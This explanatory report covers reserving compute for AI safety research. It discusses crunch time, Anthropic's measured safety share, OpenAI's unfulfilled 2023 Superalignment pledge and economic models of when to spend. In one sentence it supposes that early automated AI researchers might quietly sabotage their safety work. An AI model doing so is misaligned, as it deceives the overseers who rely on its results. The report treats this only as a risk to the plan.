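# Setting compute aside in advance for AI safety research

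## Why safety research may need compute set aside in advance

Compute is the work that AI chips do over time. Developers use it to train models, to run them (inference) and to do the experiments that go into the next model. Epoch AI, in *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*, counts all three uses when it estimates how much compute the largest developers have. The usual unit is the GPU-hour, which is one AI chip running for one hour. Chips differ in speed, so a total for a whole company has to use a common measure, such as hours of Nvidia's H100 chip. Josh You, in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, puts spending on compute and infrastructure by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $433 million in all of 2023.

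Setting compute aside for AI safety research means arranging now for some computing power to go later to research on keeping AI systems under human control and making them do what people intend. The case for doing this starts with AI developers' plans.

### The plan to make AI safe with AI

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all expect AI to do much of the work of making later AI safe. Ajeya Cotra, then an adviser at the grantmaker Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), noted that their published safety plans share this element in an interview with 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that runs a podcast on global risks. She found some of the three vaguer about it than others. OpenAI has since stated it fairly plainly. Its *Research acceleration* (2026) gives March 2028 as the target for an automated AI researcher, and adds that such a system "can also be an automated safety or alignment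 researcher". Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says the company is already delegating a growing share of AI development to AI, a trend that could end in a system able to design its own successor.

Some evidence suggests that compute can be turned into safety research in this way. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes an April 2026 demonstration in which nine Claude agents worked in parallel on an open-ended safety problem, proposing hypotheses, running experiments and sharing results in a common forum. Over a total of 800 agent-hours, using about $18,000 of compute, they closed 97% of the performance gap that the task measured. Two human researchers closed 23% in a week. This was a single task with a measurable score, which much safety work lacks. At the same rate of about $22 per agent-hour, running ten thousand agents around the clock for a year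 would cost roughly $2 billion.

The plan depends on crunch time, the possibly short period between AI automating AI research and AI becoming too powerful to control. During it, a developer would have a lot of capable AI labor and a last chance to direct that labor to safety. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Cotra, summarizes her view of its length as "perhaps a year or less". She thinks the plan needs at least six months or so, long enough for people to notice the window and act. If AI went from useful to uncontrollable in days or weeks, there would be no time to redirect anything. Spare compute also wouldn't help much if the first automated researchers were good at improving AI and bad at everything else, or if they were quietly sabotaging their safety work. Cotra is fairly hopeful on these last two points, partly because much safety research looks like ordinary machine-learning research, where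 AI already helps most.

Crunch time may be close, or may have begun. In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" its own threshold for dramatically accelerated progress. The threshold is met when capabilities advance at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and AI's automation of research is a plausible cause. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) says she thinks Anthropic has already crossed it. She bases this on an investigation by METR, the evaluation group where she now works, though she took no part in it.

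Researchers disagree about how much of the speed-up comes from AI itself. METR estimates 80%. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues for less than half, because a lab whose researchers become more productive will also buy them more compute for experiments. Tadepalli uses a model by Ryan Greenblatt in which software progress is proportional to labor to the power 0.55 times research compute to the power 0.45. In this model, doubling compute while labor stays fixed speeds up progress by a factor of about 1.37. The model concerns progress in capabilities, and the exponents for safety research could well differ. But when AI does the research, labor also runs on chips, so both inputs draw on the same stock of compute, and whoever allocates that stock decides how much safety research gets done.

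### No company has named a fraction

Cotra guessed that if the plan failed, it would be because the companies did not carry it out. When 80,000 Hours recorded the interview on October 20, 2025, none of them had said what fraction of its AI labor it would move to safety at crunch time, when each would be under great pressure from its competitors. She suggested that a company with the equivalent of 100,000 very able workers might put "maybe only 100" of them on AI safety. That would probably be more safety labor than the company had before, but very little relative to the speed of everything else.

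In 2023, OpenAI promised safety research 20% of the compute it had secured by then, but it did not keep the promise. The commitment excluded compute acquired later, and OpenAI did not specify how AI labor would be used at crunch time.

More than a year after the interview, the gap appears to remain. On November 19, 2026, in *We need commitments for 25% compute for safety by 205 ECI points*, the pseudonymous ptd (2026) was still asking for a first commitment. (The ECI is Epoch AI's index of general capability, on which OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scores 169.) ptd takes the 25% from the share of capital costs that nuclear plants spend on safety, a loose analogy, and concedes that the demand is modest compared with other proposals. None of the three companies seems to have made such a commitment publicly, before or since.

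*OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* (Constantin, 2026) reports OpenAI's August 2026 statement on how much compute its new monitoring uses. That 20% is for monitoring models as they work. It is not a commitment to safety research, though it is easy to mistake for one.

In the interview, Wiblin raised the possibility of setting the amount by law, or by an agreement among the companies to spend, say, half their compute on safety so that none lost ground. Cotra expected an agreement to run into antitrust law. She also doubted that regulators enforcing a legal requirement would have the technical expertise to decide, team by team, what counts as safety research. She preferred that companies raise the safety share of their internal compute on a schedule as AI improved, so that no huge jump would be necessary at the end, and that they report how they divided labor and compute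 between safety and capabilities.

### Anthropic's 6%

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in part on September 17, 2026, covers how much AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee AI agents, and where compute goes. Anthropic tracks compute because it is "among the most verifiable inputs to the AI R&D process" (quoted in Wheatley, 2026, *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*). The company also said this tracking could support, among other things, reserving resources for safety work, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July*.

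In the week of July 13 to 20, 2026, safety research took about 6% of the compute that Anthropic used for AI research and development. The Chinese technology site IT之家 (IT Home) reports in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) that the safety share was about 12% within the research that AI itself carried out. This is the closest figure on record to the quantity Cotra asked about, and it is far above her one in a thousand. But it covers only one company in one week, and Anthropic is free to halve it the next week.

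A safety share, meaning the fraction of a developer's compute that goes to safety research, is only as informative as its denominator. Anthropic's denominator is research and development. It leaves out the compute that serves customers, the separate compute that runs safety classifiers (programs that screen for misuse) and any chips standing idle. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, give an invented but helpful breakdown of a lab's whole compute:

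| Use | Share of all compute |
|---|---|
| Research and development that advances capabilities | 64% |
| Other research and development | 4% |
| Serving customers | 19% |
| Serving customers, with the results fed back into training | 2% |
| Safeguard classifiers | 4% |
| Idle | 7% |

"Other research and development" is the closest match here to safety research. It makes up 4% of the total and, because research and development as a whole is 68% of the total, about 6% of research and development. A lab could truthfully report either number, or 8% of the total if it also counted the classifiers. For the same reason, it would be a mistake to multiply Anthropic's 6% by its $10 billion quarterly bill, which covers the whole company.

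The share also depends on what counts as safety research. Anthropic calls its estimate conservative because it left out work that advances both safety and capabilities. According to IT之家, Anthropic also points out that safety research usually needs less compute than training a frontier model, so a share of compute understates the effort. This is a fair objection to using 6% to measure how much a company cares about safety. The objection is weaker at crunch time, when AI running on chips would do much of the research.

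Anthropic expects its numbers to shift if developers coordinate on slowing down. That is a forecast, and a forecast binds nobody.

### Why a sincere promise may not hold

A lab's leaders might sincerely promise a fraction of their compute to safety research and still break the promise, because the plan could be what economists call time-inconsistent. Such a plan is the best one when it is made but no longer the best when the time comes to carry it out. Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott set out the problem in *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977). In one of their examples, a government doesn't want houses built on a flood plain, so it refuses to pay for flood defenses there. Once houses are built, however, protecting them becomes the better policy. Builders foresee this, so they build. The government ends up worse off than if it had been unable to change its mind, even though nobody was foolish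 or dishonest.

A lab that promises to redirect compute is in a similar position. In a made-up example with arbitrary units, being believed today is worth 5 to the lab, perhaps because it attracts recruits or makes regulators more patient. When the promise comes due, moving the compute to safety gains the lab 6 in reduced danger but loses it 10 in ground to rivals.

| What happens | Today | At crunch time | Total for the lab |
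|---|---|---|---|
| No promise | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Promise believed and kept | 5 | 6 − 10 | 1 |
| Promise believed, then broken freely | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Promise disbelieved, then broken freely | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A binding promise is worth making, since 5 + 6 − 10 = 1. But by crunch time the lab has already received the 5. Keeping the promise would then bring a gain of 6 and a loss of 10, so the lab breaks it and avoids a net loss of 4. Outsiders who can do the same calculation will not believe the promise, so the lab gets nothing instead of the 1 it would have gained from a binding promise.

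The solution is for the lab to lose more by breaking the promise than by keeping it. The cost of reversal is what a developer would lose by taking the compute back for another use. In the example, the lab keeps its word only if the cost of reversal is more than 4. In general, suppose being believed is worth *b* to the lab, keeping the promise gains it *g* and loses it *c*, and the cost of reversal is *R*. The lab benefits from a binding promise when *b* + *g* > *c*, and it keeps the promise when *R* > *c* − *g*.

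The cost *c* depends on how close the rivals are, which nobody knows in advance. If *c* turns out to be 12, the lab will break any promise whose cost of reversal is below 6, so an arrangement that would hold against distant rivals can fail against close ones. A lab also does best from an arrangement that only looks hard to undo. If the cost of reversal is 3 and the public trusts the promise, the lab can collect its 5, break the promise and come out 2 ahead, which is more than the 1 it would get by keeping it. Outsiders therefore need some way to check how hard an arrangement really is to undo.

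Going back on a commitment to set compute aside would also hurt a company's reputation, and in ordinary business that is often enough to deter it. This deterrent may be weakest in crunch time, because a company that expects the coming year to settle its position for good has less reason to care who trusts it afterwards.

An economic model in Gan (2026), *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, partly answers the objection that committing compute early is wasteful because nobody yet knows what safety research will need. In the model, a lab divides its compute among capability research, safety research and customers. Among the rules Gan tested that hold these shares constant, committing before the safety technology is known does little harm, unless safety work also advances capabilities. That exception could be large, given that Anthropic had enough mixed work to mention leaving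 it out of its count. The model also has a regulator minimize the danger, so the result concerns the harm from an early commitment that everyone keeps, and whether a lab would keep one remains open.

A pledge is a public statement that a developer will spend compute on safety research, and unless something else backs it, a developer that breaks it loses only reputation. A standing safety share is the fraction of its compute that a developer spends on safety research now, measured against a stated denominator, and the developer can change it from week to week. A reserve is any asset or right that someone holds now so that compute can go to safety research later. It has to consist of contracts, chips, money or legal rights, because unused GPU-hours can't be saved. These forms of reserve differ greatly in how much a developer would lose by taking them back, and each should be judged by the size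 of that loss.

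## OpenAI's 20 percent pledge

In July 2023 OpenAI promised a specific amount of compute to safety research, backed only by its reputation. Less than a year later it dissolved the team it had announced with the pledge, and people familiar with the team's work said the team had never received close to the promised amount. This is the closest thing there is to a test of an unsecured promise. It is hard to settle whether OpenAI broke its promise, because the wording left so much open.

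### What OpenAI promised

OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) announced a team led by Ilya Sutskever, then the company's chief scientist, and Jan Leike, its head of alignment (the work of getting AI systems to do what people intend). The team had four years to work out how to align superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people. It planned to build a roughly human-level automated alignment researcher and then scale up its work using "vast amounts of compute". This was an early version of the plan to use AI to make AI safe, and OpenAI pledged 20 percent of the compute it had secured by then to the effort.

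OpenAI stated the pledge twice in its announcement. In the summary at the top, it said it was "dedicating 20% of the compute we've secured to date to this effort". Further down, it promised "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to solving superintelligence alignment. Both versions count only the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023.

Many people thought the pledge was larger than it was. Introducing an interview with Leike that August, Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours said that OpenAI would be giving the project over 20% of its computational resources. Tech Brew, a technology newsletter, was still describing the pledge in 2026 as a fifth of the company's computing power. OpenAI had little reason to correct them, because the announcement was also a job advertisement, and a fifth of all its compute was a better offer to researchers than a fifth of what it had that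 summer.

### What a frozen denominator does

Let *C* be the GPU-hours that OpenAI's July 2023 chips could deliver in a year. Suppose the company's total compute triples each year, from *C* in the first year to 27*C* in the fourth. The pledge could mean a fixed total of 20% of *C*, or 5% of *C* a year if OpenAI spends it evenly over the four years. It could also mean a fifth of those chips for all four years, which is 20% of *C* every year.

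| Year | Total compute | Safety share at 5% of *C* a year | Safety share at 20% of *C* a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | *C* | 5% | 20% |
| 2 | 3*C* | 1.7% | 6.7% |
| 3 | 9*C* | 0.6% | 2.2% |
| 4 | 27*C* | 0.2% | 0.7% |
| All four | 40*C* | 0.5% | 2% |

Twenty percent of all compute each year would have come to 8*C* over the four years, ten times as much as a fifth of the original chips would deliver and forty times as much as the fixed quantity. On these assumptions, even 1% of all compute each year would have given safety research twice as much as the fixed quantity.

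The tripling is an assumption. If total compute instead grows by a factor of *g* each year, a first-year share of *s* shrinks to *s*/*g*³ by the fourth. With doubling, 20% becomes 2.5%, and it ends below 1% only if compute grows more than about 2.7-fold a year. If "secured" covered chips that OpenAI had ordered but not yet received, *C* would be larger and the dilution would come later. But growth was certainly large. In a later letter to the company, Senator Elizabeth Warren listed commitments to buy $250 billion of cloud computing from Microsoft and $300 billion from Oracle, and at least 10 gigawatts of computing power from the chipmaker Nvidia. These commitments are not part of the total used to calculate the pledged 20%.

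The growth in OpenAI's compute also gives the company a reason to delay. If it provided nothing for three years and then the whole fixed quantity in the fourth, it would give up 0.2*C* out of 27*C*, which is less than three days of its total compute that year.

### What the team received

*OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024), a Fortune report based on about six anonymous sources, is the main account of what happened inside the company. The sources said OpenAI never gave the team the promised compute. The team got far less, through the ordinary compute budget, which the company reassesses every quarter. When the team requested extra "flex" compute between budget meetings, OpenAI's leadership routinely refused. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, delivered the refusals, and others, including chief technology officer Mira Murati, took part in the decisions. The team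 published experiments in which a weaker model controlled a stronger one, but one source said the shortage held back its more ambitious ideas. OpenAI did not respond to Fortune's request for comment.

According to one of Kahn's sources, OpenAI never told the team how to calculate the 20%. It could have meant 20% a year, 5% a year, or 1% or 2% a year for three years with the bulk in the fourth. So the team couldn't show in any given quarter that the company was behind on its pledge, and its requests for GPUs simply competed with everyone else's.

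The sources disagreed about when the team's compute shortage began. Five said that it got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever voted with other board members to fire the chief executive, Sam Altman, who returned within days. Sutskever never came back to work, and the team lost the one person with enough standing in the company to win arguments over compute. Another source said that the shortage had existed from the beginning. If the five are right, the pledge depended on Sutskever's influence, but the other account implies that it was failing even before he left.

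The most specific figure comes from a New Yorker investigation published in April 2026. According to Tech Brew's account of it, the team got only around 1% to 2% of OpenAI's compute, on the oldest hardware. It's unclear whether the percentage is of the July 2023 compute or of whatever OpenAI had at the time, but the difference is modest over the team's short life. Even if OpenAI's total had already doubled, 2% of it would be 4% of *C*, still less than the 5% a year that an even schedule requires. The figure is compatible with the pledge only if OpenAI meant to deliver most of the compute later.

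Sutskever and Leike left in May 2024. Leike wrote publicly that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". OpenAI then told the remaining members, about 25 people, that it was disbanding the team and reassigning them. In *Why OpenAI’s Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea*, Holmes relays the company's explanation that it was folding them into its wider research arm instead of keeping them apart. That may or may not have been better for the research, but it removed the group with the most obvious interest in asking what had happened to the pledged 20%.

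### Who the compute was for

That July, five members of the U.S. Senate (2024) asked Altman in a letter whether OpenAI planned to honor its commitment "to dedicate 20 percent of its computing resources to research on AI safety". If so, they asked what steps it was taking, and if not, what percentage it was actually dedicating. Their question left out the pledge's phrase "secured to date", which made the promise much larger. It also replaced superintelligence alignment with AI safety, making the promise much easier to keep.

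OpenAI replied that it was upholding a commitment to give AI safety at least 20% of the computing resources it "had secured", over several years, and that this had always covered safety efforts across the company, not just one team. Because it said it was keeping the commitment, it didn't have to give the actual percentage. Altman's post on August 1, which NDTV reproduced, also spoke of "safety efforts across the entire company" but left out the past tense, so a reader could again take the 20% to be a share of all OpenAI's computing resources, not only those it had already secured.

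The 2023 wording supports half of this reply. The summary does seem to promise the compute to the new team, since "this effort" comes right after the news that OpenAI was starting one. But in the body of the announcement, OpenAI called the team its "chief basic research bet" and said it expected many teams to contribute. Leike himself hesitated between these two readings in a July 2023 interview on AXRP, a podcast on AI safety research. He said that the compute was going "to this effort", then rephrased this as the effort of alignment (*Superalignment with Jan Leike*, 2023). So OpenAI can fairly say that it never promised all of the compute to one team.

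OpenAI can't fairly say that it promised the compute to safety in general, because both sentences concern superintelligence. It also described the new team's work as additional to its existing efforts to make current models like ChatGPT safer and to deal with misuse, bias, disinformation and other risks. The best counterargument is that OpenAI expected contributions ranging from new methods "to scaling them up to deployment", which might include some work on current products. Even so, that work would have to be on aligning superintelligence, which excludes much of what a company calls safety.

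The broad reading makes the pledge almost impossible to break. According to *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026), OpenAI's monitoring uses 20% as much compute as the inference it covers. In the tripling example, OpenAI's fourth-year compute is 27*C*. If OpenAI monitored inference that made up 3.7% of that year's total, the monitoring would use 0.2*C*, the entire fixed quantity, and OpenAI could keep its 2023 promise without doing any alignment experiments.

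Later testimony hasn't settled how much compute the team received. Several of the people involved testified under oath in Elon Musk's lawsuit over OpenAI's move away from its nonprofit origins. The lawyers' questions in the published excerpts of Sutskever's October 2025 deposition, *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, are mostly about the firing of Altman. At the trial in May 2026, Sutskever testified that the Superalignment team had been doing OpenAI's most important work "for the long term", according to AI News' *Ilya Sutskever Stands by His Role in Sam Altman’s OpenAI Ouster* (2026), which gives no compute figure. Rosie Campbell, who had worked on a different safety team, testified that she learned at the end of 2024 that both teams were to close, as Piedmont Exedra reported. That conflicts with Kahn's report on Superalignment, which is better evidence for the date because it came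 out the week after the team closed. The jury sided with Altman, KTVU's *Federal jury verdict sides with OpenAI's Altman over Elon Musk* reports, and the judge dismissed Musk's claims, which were not about the compute pledge.

The team did not get the compute that most people, including its own members, thought OpenAI had promised. But OpenAI has until July 2027 to satisfy the pledge's literal wording, which it could do cheaply and may already have done. OpenAI could settle the question by publishing how much compute it has put toward the pledge, but it doesn't seem to have done so.

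### What an enforceable promise has to state

Each gap in the pledge is a missing term that could have been written down. The terms in the right-hand column are illustrative, and the 20% figure is kept only for comparison.

| Term | OpenAI's pledge in 2023 | A version that someone could enforce |
|---|---|---|
| Denominator | Compute "secured to date" | All compute used for research and development in the same quarter |
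| Schedule | "Over the next four years" | At least 20% in every quarter |
| Chip generation | Not stated | The same mix of old and new chips that capabilities research gets |
| Beneficiary | "This effort", or superintelligence alignment | Listed kinds of research, with a named person entitled to claim the compute |
| Priority in the queue | Not stated | Safety jobs run first until they reach their share |
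| Reporting | Not stated | Quarterly figures to an outside body, and staff free to dispute them |
| Remedy for breach | None | A loss larger than the developer's gain from breaking the promise |

Pledging a percentage of a developer's compute as it grows commits the developer to far more than pledging the same percentage of a fixed amount, so a serious negotiation would probably end with a smaller percentage. That would be fine, because the arithmetic above suggests that the size of the percentage matters less than which compute it applies to. The schedule also has to cover missed GPU-hours. If a developer can make them up a year late, and its compute has tripled in the meantime, they will take up only a third as large a share of its compute. The developer should therefore owe a share of the compute it has when it makes up the shortfall.

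Chip generation matters because older chips do less work per hour. If new chips do three times as much work per hour, a lab that promised 900 GPU-hours can hand over 900 hours on its oldest chips, which do only as much work as 300 hours on the new ones. Counting in H100-hours corrects for this difference, but old chips may also have too little memory to run the newest models, which are often the ones that safety researchers most need to study. The promise should also cover the mix of chips.

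Naming a beneficiary means specifying which work counts and who can complain. According to Tech Brew, Altman told the New Yorker that OpenAI would still run "safety projects, or at least safety-adjacent projects", and without a definition, the category could include work only loosely related to safety. The person entitled to claim the compute should keep that right if the company reorganizes, since whatever claim Superalignment had ended when the team was disbanded.

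A share of the compute budget is less useful if safety jobs always wait behind product launches. After OpenAI tightened security for its Astra models in August 2026, many workloads had to stop until engineers could move them to safer environments, and OpenAI said it would move safety and alignment workloads first. That decision applied to one migration, and the company can reverse it at will, but a compute pledge could include a similar rule.

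Reporting failed in 2023 and 2024 partly because the people who knew the facts had reason to keep quiet. Kahn's sources feared for their jobs or their vested equity, since OpenAI's exit agreements at the time let it take back the equity of former staff who criticized it. Altman said the company had never enforced this term and was changing it. In testimony submitted to the Senate in September 2024, William Saunders (2024), a former OpenAI researcher, pointed out that ordinary whistleblower protections focus on illegal activity. Those protections would help little here, because giving a safety team less compute than the company promised in a blog post is probably not illegal. An enforceable promise should release staff from confidentiality about whether the company is keeping it.

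OpenAI could presumably report each quarter what share of its compute goes to safety without much difficulty, since it has already published weekly changes in GPU allocation by model class. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed* describes an OpenAI chart of its GPU allocation. In the week after the company restricted its Astra models, the allocation to those models fell by 59.2% and the allocation to other model classes rose by 17.2%. Outsiders would still need a way to check a reported safety share.

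Without a remedy, the other six terms only make a breach easier to see. In the earlier example, where breaking the promise left the lab 4 ahead, a penalty of 3 would not deter it. OpenAI drew criticism and may have lost staff, though it's hard to say how many of the researchers who left in those months did so over compute. It later signed computing contracts worth hundreds of billions of dollars, so the penalty for reversing its pledge was evidently low enough to bear. A larger penalty needs a legal form that gives somebody the right to collect it.

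The pledge's schedule is a harder problem than its drafting. Its four years end in July 2027, eight months before OpenAI's target date for an automated AI researcher, so even full delivery would leave nothing promised for the period when such a system could do the most safety work. In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, writes that the company must focus its increasingly automated research on alignment and monitoring, but he doesn't specify what share of compute this work should get. A developer that took this seriously would want to schedule much of its safety compute near crunch time, but outsiders would then learn of a breach later than under any other schedule. They could check such a promise earlier only if the developer held something in the meantime that they could inspect.

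## Why compute cannot be stored, and whether to spend it now or later

A developer can't show outsiders a store of saved compute, because an unused GPU-hour can't be used later. A cluster of 1,000 chips that stands idle for a year forgoes 8.76 million GPU-hours. *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that renters were paying about $2.74 an hour for an H100 in mid-October 2026. At that price, leaving 1,000 H100s idle for a year would waste about $24 million. At crunch time, the cluster could still run only 1,000 chips at once, the same as if it had never been idle.

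The assets that a reserve can hold instead do last, but each can lose value in its own way.

### What lasts

| Asset | What it provides at crunch time | How it loses value |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | GPU-hours, whatever the market price | Newer chips do more work per hour, and old ones eventually fail |
| Power and data-center space | Somewhere to run chips | Slowly, but it is useless without chips |
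| Money | Whatever it can buy at the time | Rents may rise faster than the investment grows |
| Contract rights | GPU-hours at a price fixed earlier | The right expires, or the seller fails to deliver |
| Research results | Knowledge that researchers already have | The results may not apply to stronger models |

Chips have held their value better than some investors expected. In 2025 the investor Michael Burry accused large technology companies of inflating their profits by overestimating how long AI chips last, as 정 (2026) recalls in *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑*. But rents for the H100, which Nvidia launched in 2022, rose by almost 60% in the year to November 2026, according to 星島日報's *英偉達股價腰斬 舊款芯片租金反升六成* (2026). *CoreWeave proves Nvidia's aging AI GPUs from 2020 can generate profit*, from Tom's Hardware, reports that CoreWeave, a company that rents out AI chips, has signed contracts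 running into 2029 for the A100, a chip from 2020.

Some of the reasons may be temporary. 정 attributes the demand for H100s to a shortage of newer chips, and 星島日報 mentions tighter credit as another possible cause. A more durable reason, given in Ornn's *The Economics of Open-Weight Inference*, is that older chips can make money by running open-weight models, which anyone can download. Ornn runs a chip-rental platform and sells price data, so it stands to gain from an active market for old chips.

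Even chips that keep their rental value become a smaller share of a lab's compute as the lab adds more. If the lab's compute doubles every six months, chips that make up a quarter of it today will make up 1.6% in two years. OpenAI's pledge was diluted in the same way because it was a share of a fixed total, and a reserve of chips can avoid this only by growing.

A chip also needs a building, cooling and electricity. Tom's Hardware gives limited power as one reason old chips stay profitable. A grid connection should outlast several generations of chips, so a developer could hold the site and install new chips as crunch time approached, but it would then have to buy them when everyone else wanted them too.

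Of these, money is the easiest to hold and the hardest to convert into compute at a known rate. Cotra suggested two hedges to 80,000 Hours. A funder could own GPUs and rent them out until they are needed or, less extremely, buy shares in Nvidia or other companies whose value should rise with the price of compute. The second hedge did badly in the autumn of 2026. By late November, Nvidia's shares had lost nearly half their value since an October high, so a funder who bought at the peak would have had about half as much to spend on compute, while H100 rents were still far above the previous year's.

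Unlike everything else in the table, compute that has already produced research results is something a developer can't take back. It can ignore the results or fail to build on them, but it can't respond to a rival's progress by reassigning GPU-hours that its safety team used last year.

### What a GPU-hour costs

In early September 2026, Ornn's hourly rates were $3.28 for an H100, $4.56 for the newer H200 and $6.75 for a B200, from the later Blackwell generation. The H100 had cost $2.69 a month earlier. In mid-October, the H100 rented for $2.74 in actual transactions, but the median advertised rate was $3.53, so a funder who budgeted from advertised rates would have overestimated the cost by more than a quarter. In late November, EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) gave implied rental prices of $9.52 for a B200 and $10.85 for a B300. These measures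 differ too much to combine into one trend.

Meanwhile, long contracts were getting cheaper. 财联社's *英伟达芯片租赁价据悉暴跌高达40%，“大空头”伯里：恐怕还要跌* (2026) relays a report that multi-year rents on some of Nvidia's most advanced chips had fallen by 30% to 40% within weeks. New U.S. export controls had left a surplus in the American market, and more expensive financing and delays in building data centers had reduced demand. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* describes a sudden oversupply, and its *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need* suggests that some developers had committed to more capacity than they could use. SpaceX cut its rate for small Blackwell clusters from about $15 an hour to between $10 and $12. Elon Musk confirmed the cut but added that the large clusters used to train big models were still getting more expensive.

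A reserve for crunch time would probably need large clusters at short notice, and prices for those were holding up. But long-term rents had fallen, which made it a good time to secure future capacity. The chief executive of Featherless AI had just signed three-to-five-year leases on B200s and B300s at 20% below October's average.

### When waiting buys more research

Suppose a funder has *B* dollars for safety compute. Renting at today's price of *p*₀ dollars per GPU-hour buys *B*/*p*₀ GPU-hours. If the funder instead invests the money for *T* years at an annual return of *r*, and the price by then is *p*ₜ, it buys *B*(1 + *r*)ᵀ/*p*ₜ. Let *q* be the amount of safety research that a GPU-hour does then, compared with one today. The funder gets more research by waiting when

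*q*(1 + *r*)ᵀ > *p*ₜ/*p*₀.

In the following made-up cases, the funder has $30 million, can earn 5% a year and might wait two years. Better AI triples the research done per GPU-hour.

| | Spend now | Wait, and rents rise 60% | Wait, and rents rise fivefold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money available | $30 million | $33.1 million | $33.1 million |
| Price per GPU-hour | $3.00 | $4.80 | $15.00 |
| GPU-hours | 10 million | 6.9 million | 2.2 million |
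| Research, measured in today's GPU-hours | 10 million | 20.7 million | 6.6 million |

Waiting doubles the amount of research in the first case and reduces it by a third in the second. If rents rose fivefold, *q* would have to exceed about 4.5 for waiting to produce more research than spending now.

Unfortunately for the funder, *q* and *p*ₜ are likely to rise together. If a GPU-hour does three times as much safety research because AI has improved, it probably also does more of the other work people rent chips for, and they will bid more for it. Cotra herself raised the possibility that at crunch time, a company could use its compute to train a more powerful AI instead of selling it, and may value that so highly that outsiders can't afford the price. If rents rise in step with the value of commercial work, holding money is worthwhile only if AI improves safety research about as fast as it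 improves that work. A growing supply of chips would help the funder, but nobody knows by how much.

If a funder owns chips, or has a right to rent them at a price fixed today, the amount of compute it gets later doesn't depend on the future market price. In the table's last case, a right to rent at $4 would give the funder 8.3 million GPU-hours, equivalent to almost 25 million of today's, even with the market price at $15. This is the main financial argument for holding a reserve in chips or contracts rather than cash.

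The formula also treats research as equally useful whenever it arrives, which is wrong if some of the danger has passed by then. Multiplying *q* by the fraction of the danger that is still ahead corrects for this. Before crunch time, that fraction should be close to one, since most of the danger comes from AI that doesn't exist yet. Once crunch time starts, it could fall quickly.

### The argument for a rising schedule

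Cotra gives a reason to expect *q* to jump at crunch time. AI that can automate AI research can also improve AI at tasks it does badly, such as moral philosophy or defending against biological weapons. Training a model for one of those fields might not be worth the effort today but might be easy then. More than 80% of her own organization's grant money went to salaries at the time, and she thought that within a few years most of it might go to renting GPUs or buying access to models.

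But she did not conclude that safety work should wait. Some of it, such as stockpiling protective equipment and vaccines, has lead times that AI can't shorten much. She argued that people should specialize now in the things AI will find hardest later.

The other problem with waiting is that organizations would find it hard to expand safety work suddenly. Cotra thought that any plan needing a large corporation to change course abruptly faces "big headwinds". Wiblin worried that a lab would spend the window debating what to do. He also imagined a funder's leaders dithering for fear of spending $10 billion on a false alarm, which Cotra agreed was plausible. At her organization, a junior employee typically proposed a grant, which then went through two to four layers of approval. She didn't think that process could handle a decision to put a billion dollars into one kind of automated research.

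This is why Cotra prefers a schedule on which the safety share rises as AI improves, though she left the numbers open. For example, a lab that starts by giving safety 6% of its research compute could double that share every eight months, reaching 12%, then 24%, then 48% after two years. At each step, its staff would have time to learn which experiments are worth scaling up and how much automated work they can check.

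A rising schedule would also let outsiders catch a breach before crunch time, because they could compare the promised figure with the actual one every few months.

A lab following the schedule may still be tempted to stop, though. In the example, the final step moves 24% of research compute, more than the two earlier steps combined, and it falls when competition is strongest. A lab might keep to its schedule for sixteen months and then abandon it at the step that matters most. If a reserve is useful in such a schedule, it is probably for securing that last step.

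### Gan's model of when to spend

Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, has worked out the timing problem in the most detail. Gan's model covers an 18-month takeoff period, from when AI can automate coding to when it outperforms top human experts, which corresponds roughly to crunch time. The lab's compute doubles every six months, so it grows eightfold over the period.

The reference allocation, which Gan calls full speed, gives 50% of the lab's compute to capability research, 5% to safety research and 45% to serving customers. More compute speeds up capability research, but with diminishing returns. Halving its share slows it to about 71% of its former pace and delays the end of the period by 4.1 months.

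Safety research builds up a stock of knowledge, *S*, that reduces all later danger by a factor of e⁻ˢ. Adding 0.69 to the stock halves the danger from then on. If *s* is the safety share, the stock grows each month by

0.086 × [½ + ½√(*s*/0.05)].

Half of the learning at the reference share thus happens without any dedicated compute, and quadrupling the share from 5% to 20% speeds up learning by only 50%. The danger is a permanent loss of human control over AI. Part of it accumulates each month that a dangerous model exists, and part comes from each advance in capability, however slowly the lab makes it. If *H* is the total danger over the whole period, the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e⁻ᴴ. Gan assumes that this probability is 75% at full speed, a figure from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a group that writes forecasts and policy proposals. Gan also runs the model with 25%.

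A regulator then chooses the shares that minimize the danger, subject to two limits. Customers may lose at most 11.5% of the services they would have received during the period, or about two months' worth, and no level of capability may arrive more than 12 months late.

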